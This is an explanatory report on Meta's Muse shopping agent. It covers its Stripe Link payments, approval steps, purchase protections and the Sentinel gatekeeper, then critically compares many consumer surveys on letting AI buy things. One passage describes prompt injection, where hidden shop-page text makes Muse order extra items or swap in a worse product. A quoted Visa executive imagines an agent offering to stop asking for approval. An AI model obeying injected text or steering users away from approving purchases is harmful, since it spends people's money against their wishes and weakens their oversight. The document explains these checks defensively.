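# Consumer reluctance to let Meta's Muse spend their money

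## What Muse is and how it pays for things

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An AI agent answers questions and also carries out tasks in other software, such as browsing, filling in forms and paying. Muse can send an email, book a trip, negotiate a bill and buy things. Its purchases are an example of agentic commerce, which means buying and selling where an AI agent does some or all of the searching, choosing and paying.

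Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Three days later Fortune reported survey evidence that most consumers would not let an AI agent buy for them. In October Meta said that more than 10 million people had set Muse up and that shopping was its most common use. These facts are hard to reconcile, partly because "letting an AI agent buy for you" can mean several different arrangements, and it matters which of them Muse offers.

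In its launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta presents Muse as something people message much as they would another person, in its own app or in WhatsApp. It also works on the web. Each user gets a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, with its own browser. Muse can therefore keep working after the user closes the app, and contact them when something changes or when it needs a decision. Most people can use Muse for free, and Meta sells subscriptions to heavier users.

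Muse launched next in Canada, on 18 September, according to Blake's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (2026). The UK followed on 24 November. Anyone aged 18 or over can use Muse there, and Meta names Currys, Marks & Spencer, Trainline and easyJet among its partners, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Customers can connect their accounts with some of these partners so that Muse can look up a booking or repeat an order. With others, Muse just navigates the website.

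### One purchase from start to finish

A parent might type into the chat that she needs a child's raincoat in size 8, for under $60, before a school trip on Friday.

Muse then looks for coats. PPC Land, an advertising news site, reported that Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's client code on launch day, found two ways it can do this. It can go through web pages in its browser, which is slow and fragile but works almost anywhere, or it can pull exact product data from the catalogue of Shopify, whose software runs many online shops. The parent can watch the browser, take it over or stop the task. Muse cannot use some shops. *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) notes that Amazon blocks it.

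Once it has found a coat, Muse puts it in the basket and goes to the checkout. This is where Link comes in. Link is the consumer payment service of Stripe, a payments company, and it stores a person's card or bank details for use across many shops. If the parent has connected her Link account, Muse sends Link a "spend request" with a maximum amount. No money has moved yet. Stripe, announcing the arrangement, said that Muse users approve the transaction total in the chat for every purchase. According to Link, whose FAQ covers all the agents that people connect to it, the user must also confirm with a passkey, a face scan or a fingerprint, and a password will not do. If she ignores the request it lapses and she pays nothing. (The FAQ gives her 30 minutes in one place and 10 in another.)

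This is an approved purchase, meaning one that the agent prepares and the user confirms before any money moves.

After she confirms, Muse checks out with the payment method she has saved in Link if the shop is one of the more than a million businesses that accept it. For other shops, Link issues a virtual card number that works only for the approved purchase, so the seller never sees her real card. Link places a hold on her own card for the amount she approved, then charges the final price, which may be slightly lower once the shop has calculated tax and shipping. The shop then ships the coat as it would any other order.

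Muse can also pay through Shop Pay, Shopify's own checkout, which Meta added later in September. Kaziukėnas also found a browser mode, in which Muse types card details into the shop's payment form, and he reported that in every mode the user must choose Allow or Deny before Muse goes ahead. The available payment methods depend on where the user lives. GeekRadar mentions Link in its account of the UK launch, but Link's FAQ restricts its agent wallet to people who opened their Link accounts in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore. A British user with a British Link account would seem to need one of the other payment methods.

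### When something goes wrong with the order

Meta advertises Muse as the first AI agent to come with Link's purchase protections, which cost the buyer nothing. Link's *What's covered with protections?* gives the ceilings for each claim on a Muse purchase:

| Protection | Most it pays per claim |
|---|---|
| Damage, loss and theft | $500 |
| Price protection, for price drops | $500 |
| No-fee returns | $250 |
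| Refund guarantee | $1,000 |

Other Link purchases can carry the first three. The refund guarantee is an extra for Muse.

The legal terms are less generous than the list. Under Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), cover depends on the shop and the product, and paying with Link does not guarantee it. Insurers back the scheme, and Stripe owes the buyer nothing if they refuse a claim. The terms also limit the scheme to residents of the United States, although Link's help page says the protections apply wherever Muse is available. The terms are the binding document, so a buyer in Canada or the UK would be unwise to count on being covered. Link's *What's not covered for refund guarantee protection?* lists further exclusions, including damaged or defective items, jewellery, art, second-hand goods and anything made to order.

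A nervous shopper is probably worried that the agent will buy the wrong thing. Suppose the coat arrives in the wrong size, a 12, and the parent has paid the $54 she approved. According to Link's FAQ, she approved only the amount, and she is responsible for whatever her agent buys, "even if they accidentally purchase a different product". Under its guidance on refunds for agent purchases, Link does not review requests where the agent chose a different product, shop or option from the one the user intended. She can return the coat under the shop's own policy, or complain to the company that runs the agent, which here is Meta.

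Link does consider refunds for other failures: a double charge, an unauthorised charge, a charge made after the customer disconnected the agent, or a charge made without the customer's fingerprint or face scan. It refunds up to the purchase price or $500, whichever is less, and the customer has 120 days to ask.

The insured protections might still help her. No-fee returns could reduce the cost of sending the coat back. The refund guarantee excludes defective goods, and Meta's launch post uses the term "return guarantee". These details suggest, but don't confirm, that the guarantee is for items a buyer wants to return but can't. Meta doesn't promise in its post to pay for Muse's mistakes, and under Link's guidance the user is responsible for them.

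GeekRadar points out that an order's total can look right even when the shoe size is wrong. To catch that kind of error, a user has to check the item, the seller and the delivery date when Muse presents the order for approval.

### Who can see what, and what Sentinel does

Meta keeps passwords and payment details in secure storage, separate from the part of the system that reads web pages, and Muse can use them without seeing them. In a safety post quoted by SiliconANGLE, Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote of the "harness", the software that runs the model, that "it doesn't see real credentials". In a Link purchase, Muse may receive the single-use card, but never the real one behind it. Muse does see the basket and the delivery address, which it needs for the order, and it can read any account the user has given it access to.

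A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Meta isolates the two at the system level. Sentinel must approve any Muse action before it reaches the internet. *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) reports that Muse proposes an action and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether an existing permission covers the action and asks the user if none does. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (The Next Web) reports that Sentinel separates read access from write access, so a user can let Muse read her email without letting it send any. She can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period.

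The main reason to want such a gatekeeper is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Meta acknowledges that nobody has solved this, according to The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition*. If a shop's page contained hidden text telling Muse to order ten raincoats, Muse might try to do it. The order would still have to get past Sentinel and then the parent. She would presumably notice a total of $540, but a switch to a worse coat at the same price would be harder to notice.

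Meta can see more user data than the talk of secure storage might suggest. The Rundown AI reported that the company can access users' data when needed to operate, secure or support the service, and can train its models on sanitised records of conversations unless the user opts out. Meta says it does not share conversations, or data on the virtual machine, with its advertising systems. At launch it also promised a "Confidential VM" for later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so Meta could not read its contents. Until users have that version, they have to rely on Meta's privacy policies.

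Stripe, by contrast, holds the real payment details through Link, along with a record of the transactions that includes the shop's name and the amount. It has no access to the order details, so its record would show the $54 but not whether it was spent on a raincoat or an umbrella. This helps explain why Stripe sends complaints about wrong items elsewhere.

The seller gets the order, a delivery address and a working payment, but not the buyer's real card details. The email address on the order may differ from the one on the buyer's Link account. The seller may also not know that an agent is shopping. When Muse uses its browser mode, the visit can look like an attack. Brent W Peterson, who writes about agentic commerce, said in the discussion quoted by PPC Land that an agent typing card details into a form "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years".

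### How much of the decision the user hands over

A shopper can hand an agent more or less of the job. The raincoat serves to show four degrees of it:

1. The agent suggests. Muse finds some coats, and the parent picks one and buys it herself on the shop's website.
2. The agent prepares a purchase for approval. Muse chooses a coat, fills the basket and shows her the total, and pays only if she agrees.
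3. The agent buys within set limits. She tells Muse to get any size 8 raincoat under $60 from either of two shops, and finds out which one she owns when the receipt arrives.
4. The agent buys freely. Muse reads about the school trip in her email, concludes that the child needs a coat, and one turns up at the door.

Full delegation means letting the agent choose and pay without asking the user about that purchase. It includes both buying within limits and buying freely. Limits cap how much a mistake can cost the user, but she can't stop it beforehand in either case.

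Muse prepares purchases for the user to approve. According to GeekRadar, Meta said at the UK launch that each purchase needs a separate approval, even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a way to pay. Axios reported that Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks once the user has authorised them, and that permissions can cover a period of time, but a user can't approve a week's shopping in advance this way. She can ask Muse to keep looking for a gift for days, but that request doesn't authorise it to buy one. If she wants to delegate less, she can decline every checkout mode, and Muse will send her to the shop's own site to finish the order.

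Link separately requires a fingerprint, face scan or passkey for each purchase so that only a human can approve the spending. It also sets a daily spending limit that users cannot raise, and purchases within that limit still need approval. Most of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the service. Kaziukėnas, an outsider, inspected the code and found an Allow or Deny step in all three modes, which agrees with the companies' accounts, at least for the code as it stood on launch day.

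In practice, approving a purchase can amount to delegating it. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action can start approving by reflex, which is why Muse requires approval only for the more sensitive ones. These include purchases, but someone who buys often could still start approving them by reflex. A parent buying a coat who taps Allow without reading has formally approved the purchase but has in effect let Muse choose the coat. Conversely, survey respondents who say they would never let an AI agent buy for them may be picturing purchases made without their approval, which Muse does not offer.

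## The survey that Fortune reported

Fortune's article of 11 September 2026 carried the headline "most people don't want AI spending their money". Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop for you*, argues that technology companies treat shopping as a chore to hand over to software, when many people enjoy it and want to keep doing it themselves. She writes that the industry's eagerness is "running ahead of consumers' willingness to actually surrender it". She lists Amazon, Google, Walmart, Disney, Uber and OpenAI as other companies with AI shoppers.

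Sataua argues that people want AI to help them shop, not to buy for them. She says asking AI to find the cheapest TV is different from letting it choose the TV. She doesn't claim that people avoid AI when they shop, and notes that AI assistants sent almost eight times as much traffic to shops' websites over the 2025 holiday season as a year earlier. She also reports, correctly, that Muse shows the user the total and waits for approval before it pays, which is the main fact that complicates the article's headline.

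Most of her evidence comes from one survey by Vogue Business, a trade publication for the fashion industry. She gives these results:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Would outsource shopping to an AI agent, even one that knew their tastes and past purchases | 31% |
| Trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries | 24% |
| Would not share card details | 72% |
| Would not share browsing history | 46% |
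| Would not share location | 40% |
| Had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty | More than half |
| Said AI consistently understood their personal style | 2% |

### Who answered, and when

Sataua's summary of the survey leaves out how many people took part and who they were. *Key takeaways from Vogue Business “The Future of AI” webinar*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a survey of over 250 consumers about AI in fashion and retail. Vogue Business presented the findings on 7 May 2026. This is very probably the survey that Fortune used. In both accounts, more than half of the respondents had no experience of AI in buying clothes or beauty products, a minority would hand their shopping to an agent, and people were wary of sharing payment details and location.

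Both accounts omit important details about the survey: the country, the dates of the fieldwork, how Vogue Business found its respondents and how the questions were worded. Vogue Business and Google did describe the sample for an older, separate study: 2,976 luxury shoppers in the US, the UK, Italy and France, each of whom had spent $1,000 or more on luxury fashion in a year, or $500 on one designer piece.

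The small sample matters less than one might expect. If Vogue Business had picked 250 people at random, the 31% would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so the true figure would probably lie between 25% and 37%, which is still a minority. The 2% is less reliable, since it amounts to about five people. But a margin of error accounts only for chance in who was picked. If Vogue Business surveyed its own readers, for example, the respondents may enjoy shopping more than most people do and be unusually slow to give it up.

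Vogue Business presented the results four months before Meta launched Muse, so the respondents can't have been thinking of Muse, its approval step, or the purchase protections that come with Link. Neither account mentions a survey question about Meta. Sataua argues against Meta separately, citing the company's privacy record and its $5 billion penalty from the Federal Trade Commission. The survey is not evidence for or against that argument.

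The survey's age is probably not a great weakness in itself. Two weeks after the launch, *Consumers trust AI to advise, but don't consent to it purchasing* (Vartabedian, 2026) reported a similar result from a poll by the payments company ACI Worldwide.

### What "outsource" could mean

Sataua writes that 31% would "outsource shopping", and Hogan Lovells writes that a minority are open to "fully delegating" it. Both are paraphrases, and the two accounts of the survey differ in other small ways. Sataua says respondents had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty, while Hogan Lovells says they had never encountered it, which is a stronger statement. Sataua also writes that most shoppers seem more interested in using AI to find deals or narrow their options. Hogan Lovells reports that respondents cared more about discovering products than about finding deals. Sataua may have been drawing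 on other evidence for the claim about deals, but it would be rash to infer much from either paraphrase's choice of verb.

The law firm's phrase sounds like full delegation, but it could also be a loose way of describing anything beyond a request for suggestions.

Suppose the parent who needed a raincoat had taken the survey. If she pictured a coat arriving unannounced, she might say no and seem more opposed to Muse than she is. She might instead say yes because she is sick of scrolling through coats and assumes she would pay for the coat herself, which would make her seem keener than she is.

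The 31% figure could depend heavily on whether the Vogue Business respondents had in mind an agent that only chooses a product or one that also pays for it. In a survey by the consultancy Accenture, 32% would let an agent make the final choice before they paid, but only 9% would let it complete purchases too, according to Chain Store Age. By comparison, 31% is about what one would expect for choosing alone, but surprisingly high if paying was included. The pollster Ipsos avoided this ambiguity by asking about an agent that chooses and buys "without approval", as Practical Ecommerce reported.

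A few respondents seem to have wanted less than full delegation. The 31% who would outsource and the 72% who would not share card details add up to more than 100%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a handful would use the agent without giving it their card details. They may have expected to pay at the end themselves, or to pay in some safer way. This is only weak evidence, because it rests on a handful of the 250 respondents.

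The question specified an agent that understands the shopper's taste and purchase history, which makes the result more damaging to the industry. That condition removes one of the best reasons for saying no, and 69% still didn't say yes. Some of them may have been unsure, since neither account mentions whether that was an option. Fewer people, 24%, trusted chatbots' recommendations, probably because the chatbots are real and the well-informed agent was hypothetical. Willingness to outsource to the agents people could use in the spring of 2026 was presumably below 31%.

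On the other hand, the question as Sataua reports it doesn't mention an approval step, spending limit or refund. Including those might have raised the figure. So 31% could overstate or understate how many people would use Muse, and there is no way to tell which from the survey.

More than half of the respondents had never shopped for fashion or beauty with AI, so they had no basis for judging whether it consistently understood their style. If Vogue Business included them when calculating the 2%, the share among people who had tried it could be 4% or a little more, which would still be a poor result for the AI.

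The headline claims more than the figures support. In a small survey of uncertain make-up, most people did not say they would hand their fashion shopping to an AI agent. This is compatible with Muse's early numbers. The 10 million people who had set Muse up by October would be about 4% of American adults even if they all lived in the United States. They could all have come from a willing minority far smaller than 31%, and setting Muse up doesn't commit anyone to buying through it.

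### Refusing to share a card number

The survey finding that comes closest to supporting the headline is that 72% would not share card details. Far fewer would withhold their browsing history or location, and Hogan Lovells adds that respondents were comfortable sharing their clothing size and past purchases. Many of the 72% were evidently bothered by sharing card details in particular, not by sharing information in general.

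One good reason to guard card details is that anyone who gets the number, expiry date and security code can try to use them at other shops, for other amounts, until the bank cancels the card. Typing those details into a chat means trusting the company behind it not to leak them next month or next year.

Link's single-use virtual card removes most of that risk, because a thief who later copied the number from the shop's records couldn't use it. Someone could consistently refuse to give an AI agent her card number but agree to this arrangement.

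A shopper who pays with Link still has to trust Stripe with her real card. Stripe says Link has over 300 million users worldwide, so many shoppers already do, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Saving a card in Muse's own secure storage, by contrast, means giving the number to Meta's service, which is much closer to what the 72% turned down.

Meta and Stripe may face a broader objection than worry about card security. People may have refused to share card details because they don't want AI involved with their money at all, in which case a single-use virtual card would do little to reassure them. Such a card also wouldn't prevent mistaken purchases, such as a coat in the wrong size. To separate these motives, a pollster would have to describe the single-use card and ask again, but the published results contain no such question.

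### Losing control of spending

Some respondents worried that they could lose control of their spending if purchases became too automatic. Sataua gives no percentage for this. Adyen, another payments company, also reports in *Retail in 2026* that shoppers worry about losing control, and lists this separately from their worries about mistakes and data.

These are worth keeping apart because an agent can work perfectly and still lead its user to spend more than she meant to. Going to a shop, or even filling in a checkout form, takes effort, which gives people time to change their minds. Muse removes most of that effort. According to Meta, it can also make suggestions unprompted and act on details the user mentioned only once. The parent who approved a $54 raincoat might next get a suggestion of matching boots for $30, and then a bag for the school trip. She wants each item when she taps Allow,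 but by the end of the month she may have approved $300 of things she would not have gone out to buy.

The approval step helps less with this than with theft or error, because it shows her the price of one purchase at a time and she is worried about the total. Meta gives users a full record of what Muse has done, so she can add up her spending afterwards if she thinks to look. A monthly budget she set herself would address her worry more directly.

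The payments industry also expects approvals to become rarer. Forestell, an executive at Visa, told Fortune (2026) in June that at first a person would still get a notification and approve most agent purchases. He asked listeners to imagine doing that a thousand times, until the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" If he is right, approving purchases is a stage on the way to full delegation, and Sataua's argument is stronger as a warning about where the industry is heading than as a description of Muse at launch. Shoppers who are uneasy about automatic spending already have some reason to be, even though Muse still asks them every time.

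### The pleasure of shopping

Sataua opens with a Saturday of having coffee with friends and wandering around spending the week's wages. She writes that shopping can be a form of therapy, though she gives no figure for how many people feel this way. This objection is different from distrust. Better security would not address it, because someone who likes choosing clothes has no reason to let even a flawless agent choose for them.

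This is also the main reason to be cautious about generalizing from fashion shoppers to everyone. Clothes depend on fit, feel and taste, and many people like looking for them. YouGov found that 60% of American clothes shoppers were interested in discovering new styles by browsing in stores, compared with 6% for general AI tools such as ChatGPT. Muse can also book travel and buy household goods, and few people enjoy browsing for things like bin bags. Someone who wouldn't let Muse buy a dress might still let it buy those.

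Gartner (2026) found that no more than 11% of American consumers would let AI make the decision even for things like household supplies, so the pleasure of choosing clothes can't explain all of the reluctance. Fashion buyers' answers also vary widely between surveys. McKinsey's *When AI meets desire* reports that 85% of luxury consumers in its survey used a general AI assistant to support their shopping decisions, while more than half of the Vogue Business respondents had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty. McKinsey's figure covers shopping decisions in general, which accounts for some of the gap, and differences in who was surveyed may account for much of the rest.

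According to Hogan Lovells, shoppers said they struggled to put outfits together and to find clothes that flattered them, yet few used AI for styling. The firm took this to mean that the tools were not good enough, that people thought badly of them, or both. Shoppers might gladly hand this work to an agent that did it well.

People who enjoy shopping mostly enjoy the looking and choosing. That is a good reason not to want AI to pick a dress, but a weak reason to object to AI paying for a dress the shopper has picked herself. Someone could spend Saturday trying on dresses with friends, think it over at home, and ask Muse on Sunday to order the green one in her size.

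## What other surveys found, and what changes the answers

Someone who asks Muse to order a dress she has already picked leaves it little to decide. Pollsters have mostly asked about delegating more than that. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of people who would let AI buy for them ranged from 9% to 69%. The 31% that Sataua took from Vogue Business falls near the middle. Opinion can't differ that much between similar groups asked a few months apart, so most of the spread must come from what the pollsters asked and how they counted the answers.

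### Ten surveys side by side

Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) has the best sample. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 4,073 American adults in September and October 2025. NORC picks households at random to recruit its panel, while most online panels consist of people who signed up. The survey included a question about an AI agent that buys routine products when it notices the user is running low, "without needing your approval each time". Some 39% would be very uncomfortable with this and another 25% somewhat uncomfortable. About 24% would be comfortable, and the rest were unsure. The question came near the end of a long questionnaire about loans, bias and AI errors, which may have made people warier, but the result is still the most reliable figure on how Americans feel about full delegation.

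In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 US adults which retail tasks they would trust AI with. 65% chose comparing prices and 14% chose placing orders. In *Shopping with AI*, Wilson (2026) reports a March 2026 survey by his employer, Ipsos, of 7,954 people in 15 countries. All of them had heard of AI tools, so the results probably slightly overstate the public's enthusiasm.

Most of the other surveys come from companies with something to sell. Forrester and Accenture advise businesses. In Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, three-quarters of online adults in the US, the UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent buying and paying autonomously. TechRadar's *Would you let AI make purchases for you?* covers a survey by Omnisend, which sells email marketing to online shops. Russell's *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption*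 describes a survey that Quad, a marketing company, hired the Harris Poll to conduct.

The British results appear to contradict each other. *Britons wary of AI making shopping decisions for them* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey by the advertising group Dentsu in which most people disliked the idea. *Almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them* (TheIndustry.fashion, 2026) reports a much warmer response to a survey by the payments company Adyen. The most enthusiastic response came from the United States, in a survey by the media agency Croud reported in *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

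| Who paid | Who answered | What the question offered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | 4,073 US adults, Sept–Oct 2025 | Full delegation, for routine products | 64% uncomfortable | Consumer Reports |
| YouGov | 1,287 US adults, Dec 2025 | AI places orders; approval not mentioned | 14% trust it | YouGov |
| Ipsos | 7,954 people aware of AI, 15 countries, March 2026 | Full delegation: AI "automatically" buys items | 9% have done it, 24% would consider it, 52% would not | Wilson |
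| Forrester | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada, April 2026 | Full delegation, even with limits and rules | Three-quarters uncomfortable | Forrester |
| Accenture | 25,590 people, 16 countries, Jan 2026 | Full delegation | 9% would allow it | Chain Store Age |
| Omnisend | US shoppers | AI makes purchases, even if it gets better deals | 66% would refuse | TechRadar |
| Quad | 2,180 US adults, Feb 2026 | Agent makes purchases; approval not mentioned | 39% trust it for everyday items; 34% comfortable for larger ones | Russell |
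| Dentsu | 2,003 UK adults, published June 2026 | AI makes purchases; approval not mentioned | 65% uncomfortable | Salivio |
| Adyen | 2,000 UK adults, Nov–Dec 2025 | AI handles the whole shopping trip, including payment | 49% of those aged 28 to 43 open to it | TheIndustry.fashion |
| Croud | Over 2,000 US consumers, published Aug 2026 | Full delegation in at least one product category | 69% open to it | ConsumerAffairs |

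Adyen's result was for people aged 28 to 43, although the headline was about "almost half of UK consumers". The article gives no figure for all adults. Older people are usually less keen, so that figure is probably lower, and Adyen's and Dentsu's results may be consistent.

Accenture's survey also found that 74% of consumers were open to an agent that negotiates deals, resolves complaints or renews subscriptions "as long as the consumer remains in full control", as Chain Store Age puts it. Only 32% would let the agent choose, and only 9% would let it choose and pay. Mastercard's *Encoding trust* presents these figures as a scale and describes the 9% as accepting an agent that buys independently within guardrails the consumer has set.

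Sponsors may benefit from either a high number or a low one. An agency like Croud can use a high number to persuade brands to prepare for AI shoppers. A payments company may benefit more from a low one if it sells products meant to reduce distrust. Forrester ends its post by inviting clients to book a guidance session. Consumer Reports sells no shopping software, but it campaigns for stronger consumer protection.

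### The same people, two different answers

The Ipsos survey has the clearest demonstration of what wording can do. Ipsos gave people a list of shopping tasks and asked whether they had used AI for each one, or would consider it. Two of the tasks involved the AI spending money:

| Task | Have done it | Would consider it | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Have AI automatically purchase items" | 9% | 24% | 52% |
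| "Monitor prices and auto-buy when they drop" | 12% | 42% | 35% |

Both tasks involve full delegation, but most respondents rejected the first, while 54% had done or would consider the second. The same people answered both questions in the same month, with the same answer choices.

In the second case, though, the shopper presumably knows what she will get, even if she doesn't know when. The parent might find a particular yellow raincoat at $70 and tell the agent to buy it if the price falls below $60.

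The second task also saves the customer money, which might explain some of its popularity. However, two-thirds of the American shoppers in the Omnisend survey refused to let AI buy for them even for better deals, so a saving alone doesn't seem to be enough. It may also help that the idea is old. ConsumerAffairs notes that Amazon's assistant can already buy an item when it reaches a price the customer has set, and the customer then has 24 hours to cancel.

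The pattern holds in all five countries for which Wilson gives both figures. In Canada, where Muse launched second, 16% had used or would consider automatic purchasing, compared with 48% for buying on a price drop. The figures were 17% and 38% in France, and 16% and 26% in Japan. Respondents in India and China were keen on both, with 60% and 66% respectively for automatic purchasing. A global average is therefore a poor guide to how Muse will do in any one country, and Meta has not launched it in the enthusiastic countries.

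The answers a survey offers also affect the result. Omnisend's 66% refusal rate came from a question that people could only accept or refuse. In January 2026 the company surveyed 1,072 US shoppers and offered degrees of comfort, according to Practical Ecommerce. Of these shoppers, 8% were fully comfortable with AI completing purchases, nearly three-quarters wanted some kind of restriction, and 20% were not comfortable at all. Some people may have changed their minds between the two surveys, but hardly enough to take refusals from 66% down to 20%. Most of the difference probably came from people who wanted restrictions, an option the first question didn't offer.

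YouGov's own results differ in the same way. In one survey, 14% trusted AI to place orders, while in another, 42% said they were likely to let AI make purchases for them. YouGov designed the second survey, of 1,000 Americans, with a director at Visa. Only about 12% were "very likely" to let AI buy things, and the other 30% were "somewhat likely", which people can say without planning to do it.

### Approval and spending limits

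Muse asks users to approve each purchase, so they don't have to accept full delegation to use it. Three American polls allow a rough estimate of how many would accept it.

In February 2026 Ipsos asked 1,500 US adults about AI that buys for them. Wilson reports that 15% would give it full autonomy, and that the other 85% wanted either to approve purchases or to set conditions based on the product and cost. Of the full sample, 557 people, or about 37%, said it depended on the product or cost. Together with the 15% who would give full autonomy, roughly half of Americans would let an agent buy at least something without asking.

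The other polls give lower figures. Visa and the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 2,000 US adults in January and February, and Chain Store Age's *Visa: Consumers, businesses grow in acceptance of AI agents* reports that 60% would not let AI spend any amount without approval, so at most 40% would. Among the 42% in the YouGov and Visa survey who were likely to let AI buy for them, 28% would still want to approve purchases of any amount, according to EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials*. If so, about 30% of all Americans would let AI make some purchases without approval.

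The people in that 28% told YouGov that they would probably let AI make purchases for them, and also that they would want to approve every one. They were evidently thinking of something like Muse. When a survey question doesn't mention approval, some respondents will assume they would get to approve purchases.

How much approval helps is harder to say. Consumer Reports asked what would make people more comfortable with AI agents making financial decisions for them, and let them choose as many answers as they liked:

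- 47% chose being able to speak to a human at any time to override or stop the agent.
- 45% chose approving each action before it happens.
- 44% chose full reimbursement if the agent made a mistake.
- 43% chose being able to undo anything it did easily.
- 25% said nothing would make them comfortable.

Requiring the agent to ask for approval first was a popular option, but more than half the sample didn't pick it. Some may not have cared about approval. Others may have felt that an agent that has to ask first isn't really making the decision, so the option didn't fit the question.

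The 25% who said nothing would help are similar in number to the 26% in Accenture's survey who were not open to agents doing tasks even under the consumer's full control, and the 20% of Omnisend's shoppers who were not comfortable at all. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that roughly a fifth to a quarter of people object to the whole idea, so Meta is unlikely to win them over with a better checkout. The rest of the reluctance seems to depend on how the purchasing is set up.

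Spending limits seem to reassure consumers less than being able to approve a purchase. Forrester's respondents were mostly uncomfortable "even if they could set spending limits and rules in advance", and guardrails attracted just 9% in Accenture's survey. This fits with the Ipsos result on price drops. A $60 limit stops the agent from buying a $200 coat, but it doesn't stop the agent from buying one the shopper dislikes. Shoppers can prevent that by naming the coat in advance.

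Ipsos found more evidence for this when it asked Americans how an AI should pick products. Most wanted it to carry out a decision they had largely made. The most popular answer, at 29%, was that it should buy the brands they already buy most often. Another 17% wanted the cheapest item from a list they had supplied, and 16% wanted it to stick to brands they had bought before. Only 24% would leave the choice to the AI.

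Muse's approval step lets users reject a purchase, which gives them less control than choosing for themselves. A user who dislikes a coat Muse proposes can refuse it and ask for another, but she only sees the coats Muse has found. Wilson also reports that 57% of Americans would want to see the AI's reasoning every time it made a recommendation, so an approval request showing only an item and a total wouldn't satisfy them.

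### What the purchase is and what it costs

In Quad's survey, 39% of people trusted agents to make everyday purchases and 34% were comfortable with them buying larger items, a smaller gap than one would expect. The question didn't specify a price for "larger" items or whether the shopper would approve the purchase, so some people may have assumed they would get a final check on those items.

Price has a stronger effect when pollsters give actual amounts. Ipsos asked the 557 Americans whose answer depended on the product or cost how much an AI could spend:

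| Amount | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Under $10 | 22% |
| $10–49 | 26% |
| $50–99 | 23% |
| $100–249 | 16% |
| $250 or more | 8% |

Wilson adds the first two rows and says 48% would allow purchases under $50. I think this reading is wrong because the five rows add up to 95%, which suggests each person picked one ceiling.

Someone who would let the agent spend $100 would presumably let it spend $40 too. If so, the 48% are the people whose limit is under $50, and nearly everyone in the group would let it spend some amount.

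On that reading, 47% of this group, or about 17% of all adults, would let an agent buy the $54 raincoat unasked. Adding the 15% who would give AI full autonomy brings the total to about a third. This rough total assumes that the people with conditions don't mind AI buying coats.

The likely users in the YouGov and Visa survey were stricter. Among them, 81% would not want AI to spend more than $100 without authorization, and 48% would not let it spend more than $25. The public's limits are probably lower, because these respondents had already said they would probably let AI buy for them.

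Survey results depend on how answers are counted across product categories. Gartner asked 322 US consumers about each category separately and found at most 11% willing in any one. Croud counted anyone who would let AI buy without approval in at least one category, and got 69%. Suppose a survey covers ten categories and 11% of people say yes to each. If the same people say yes every time, 11% are open to at least one category. If each yes is independent of the others, the figure is 69%, the same as Croud's.

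Counting can't be the whole explanation, though. If people's answers for each category were independent, only 9% would say yes to three or more, but half of Croud's respondents did. Either they must have been more willing than Gartner's, or the question must have been more inviting. ConsumerAffairs points out that Croud's press release gave no detailed field dates or margin of error. Croud's British figure, counted the same way, was 56% (Croud, 2026).

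The same method can also produce a negative headline figure. PYMNTS's *Shoppers Are Ready for AI to Steer the Cart* reports that 95% of consumers have at least one concern about agentic commerce, from buying the wrong item to identity theft. That figure is high partly because nearly everyone has at least one concern about most things.

### Who stands behind the purchase

In *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, published the day after Meta launched Muse, Visa executive Forestell (2026) writes that only 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle payments for them, but that 61% do "when Visa is the one securing the transaction". Taken at face value, Visa's involvement raises trust from a minority of consumers to a clear majority.

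There are good reasons not to take the 61% at face value. Forestell doesn't give the wording of either question. He writes in his note on methods that the Harris Poll surveyed 2,065 people in May 2026, and that about 1,030 answered the payment question for each "brand tested". Respondents seem to have rated a list of brands that included both generative AI and Visa. In that case the 61% may mostly measure trust in Visa to handle payments, which it has done for more than sixty years, and the question may have had little to do with AI agents.

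Visa's survey with Morning Consult found a much smaller effect. In it, 28% of respondents trusted independent AI agents, 35% trusted AI supported by a payment network, and 36% trusted AI backed by a bank. A payment network's name more plausibly adds 7 points of trust than 38. Forrester's respondents had little trust in shopping agents from any company, which also makes the 38-point figure hard to believe.

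A familiar shop may help too. Bain's *Retailers Have a Secret Weapon in AI-Powered Shopping* (2026) reports that US consumers would be more comfortable with AI buying for them if a retailer they knew were involved. This finding favors the retailers Bain advises, but it is plausible because people know how to return a purchase to a shop they have used before.

Some people are more willing to let an agent buy for them if they can return the purchase. RTB House, an advertising technology firm, asked people in four countries about an agent with a $250 budget. About a third of American millennials would let it do so, and 42% would if they had seven days to return the item, according to Retail Dive. The no-fee returns that come with Link could have a similar effect on people who know about them.

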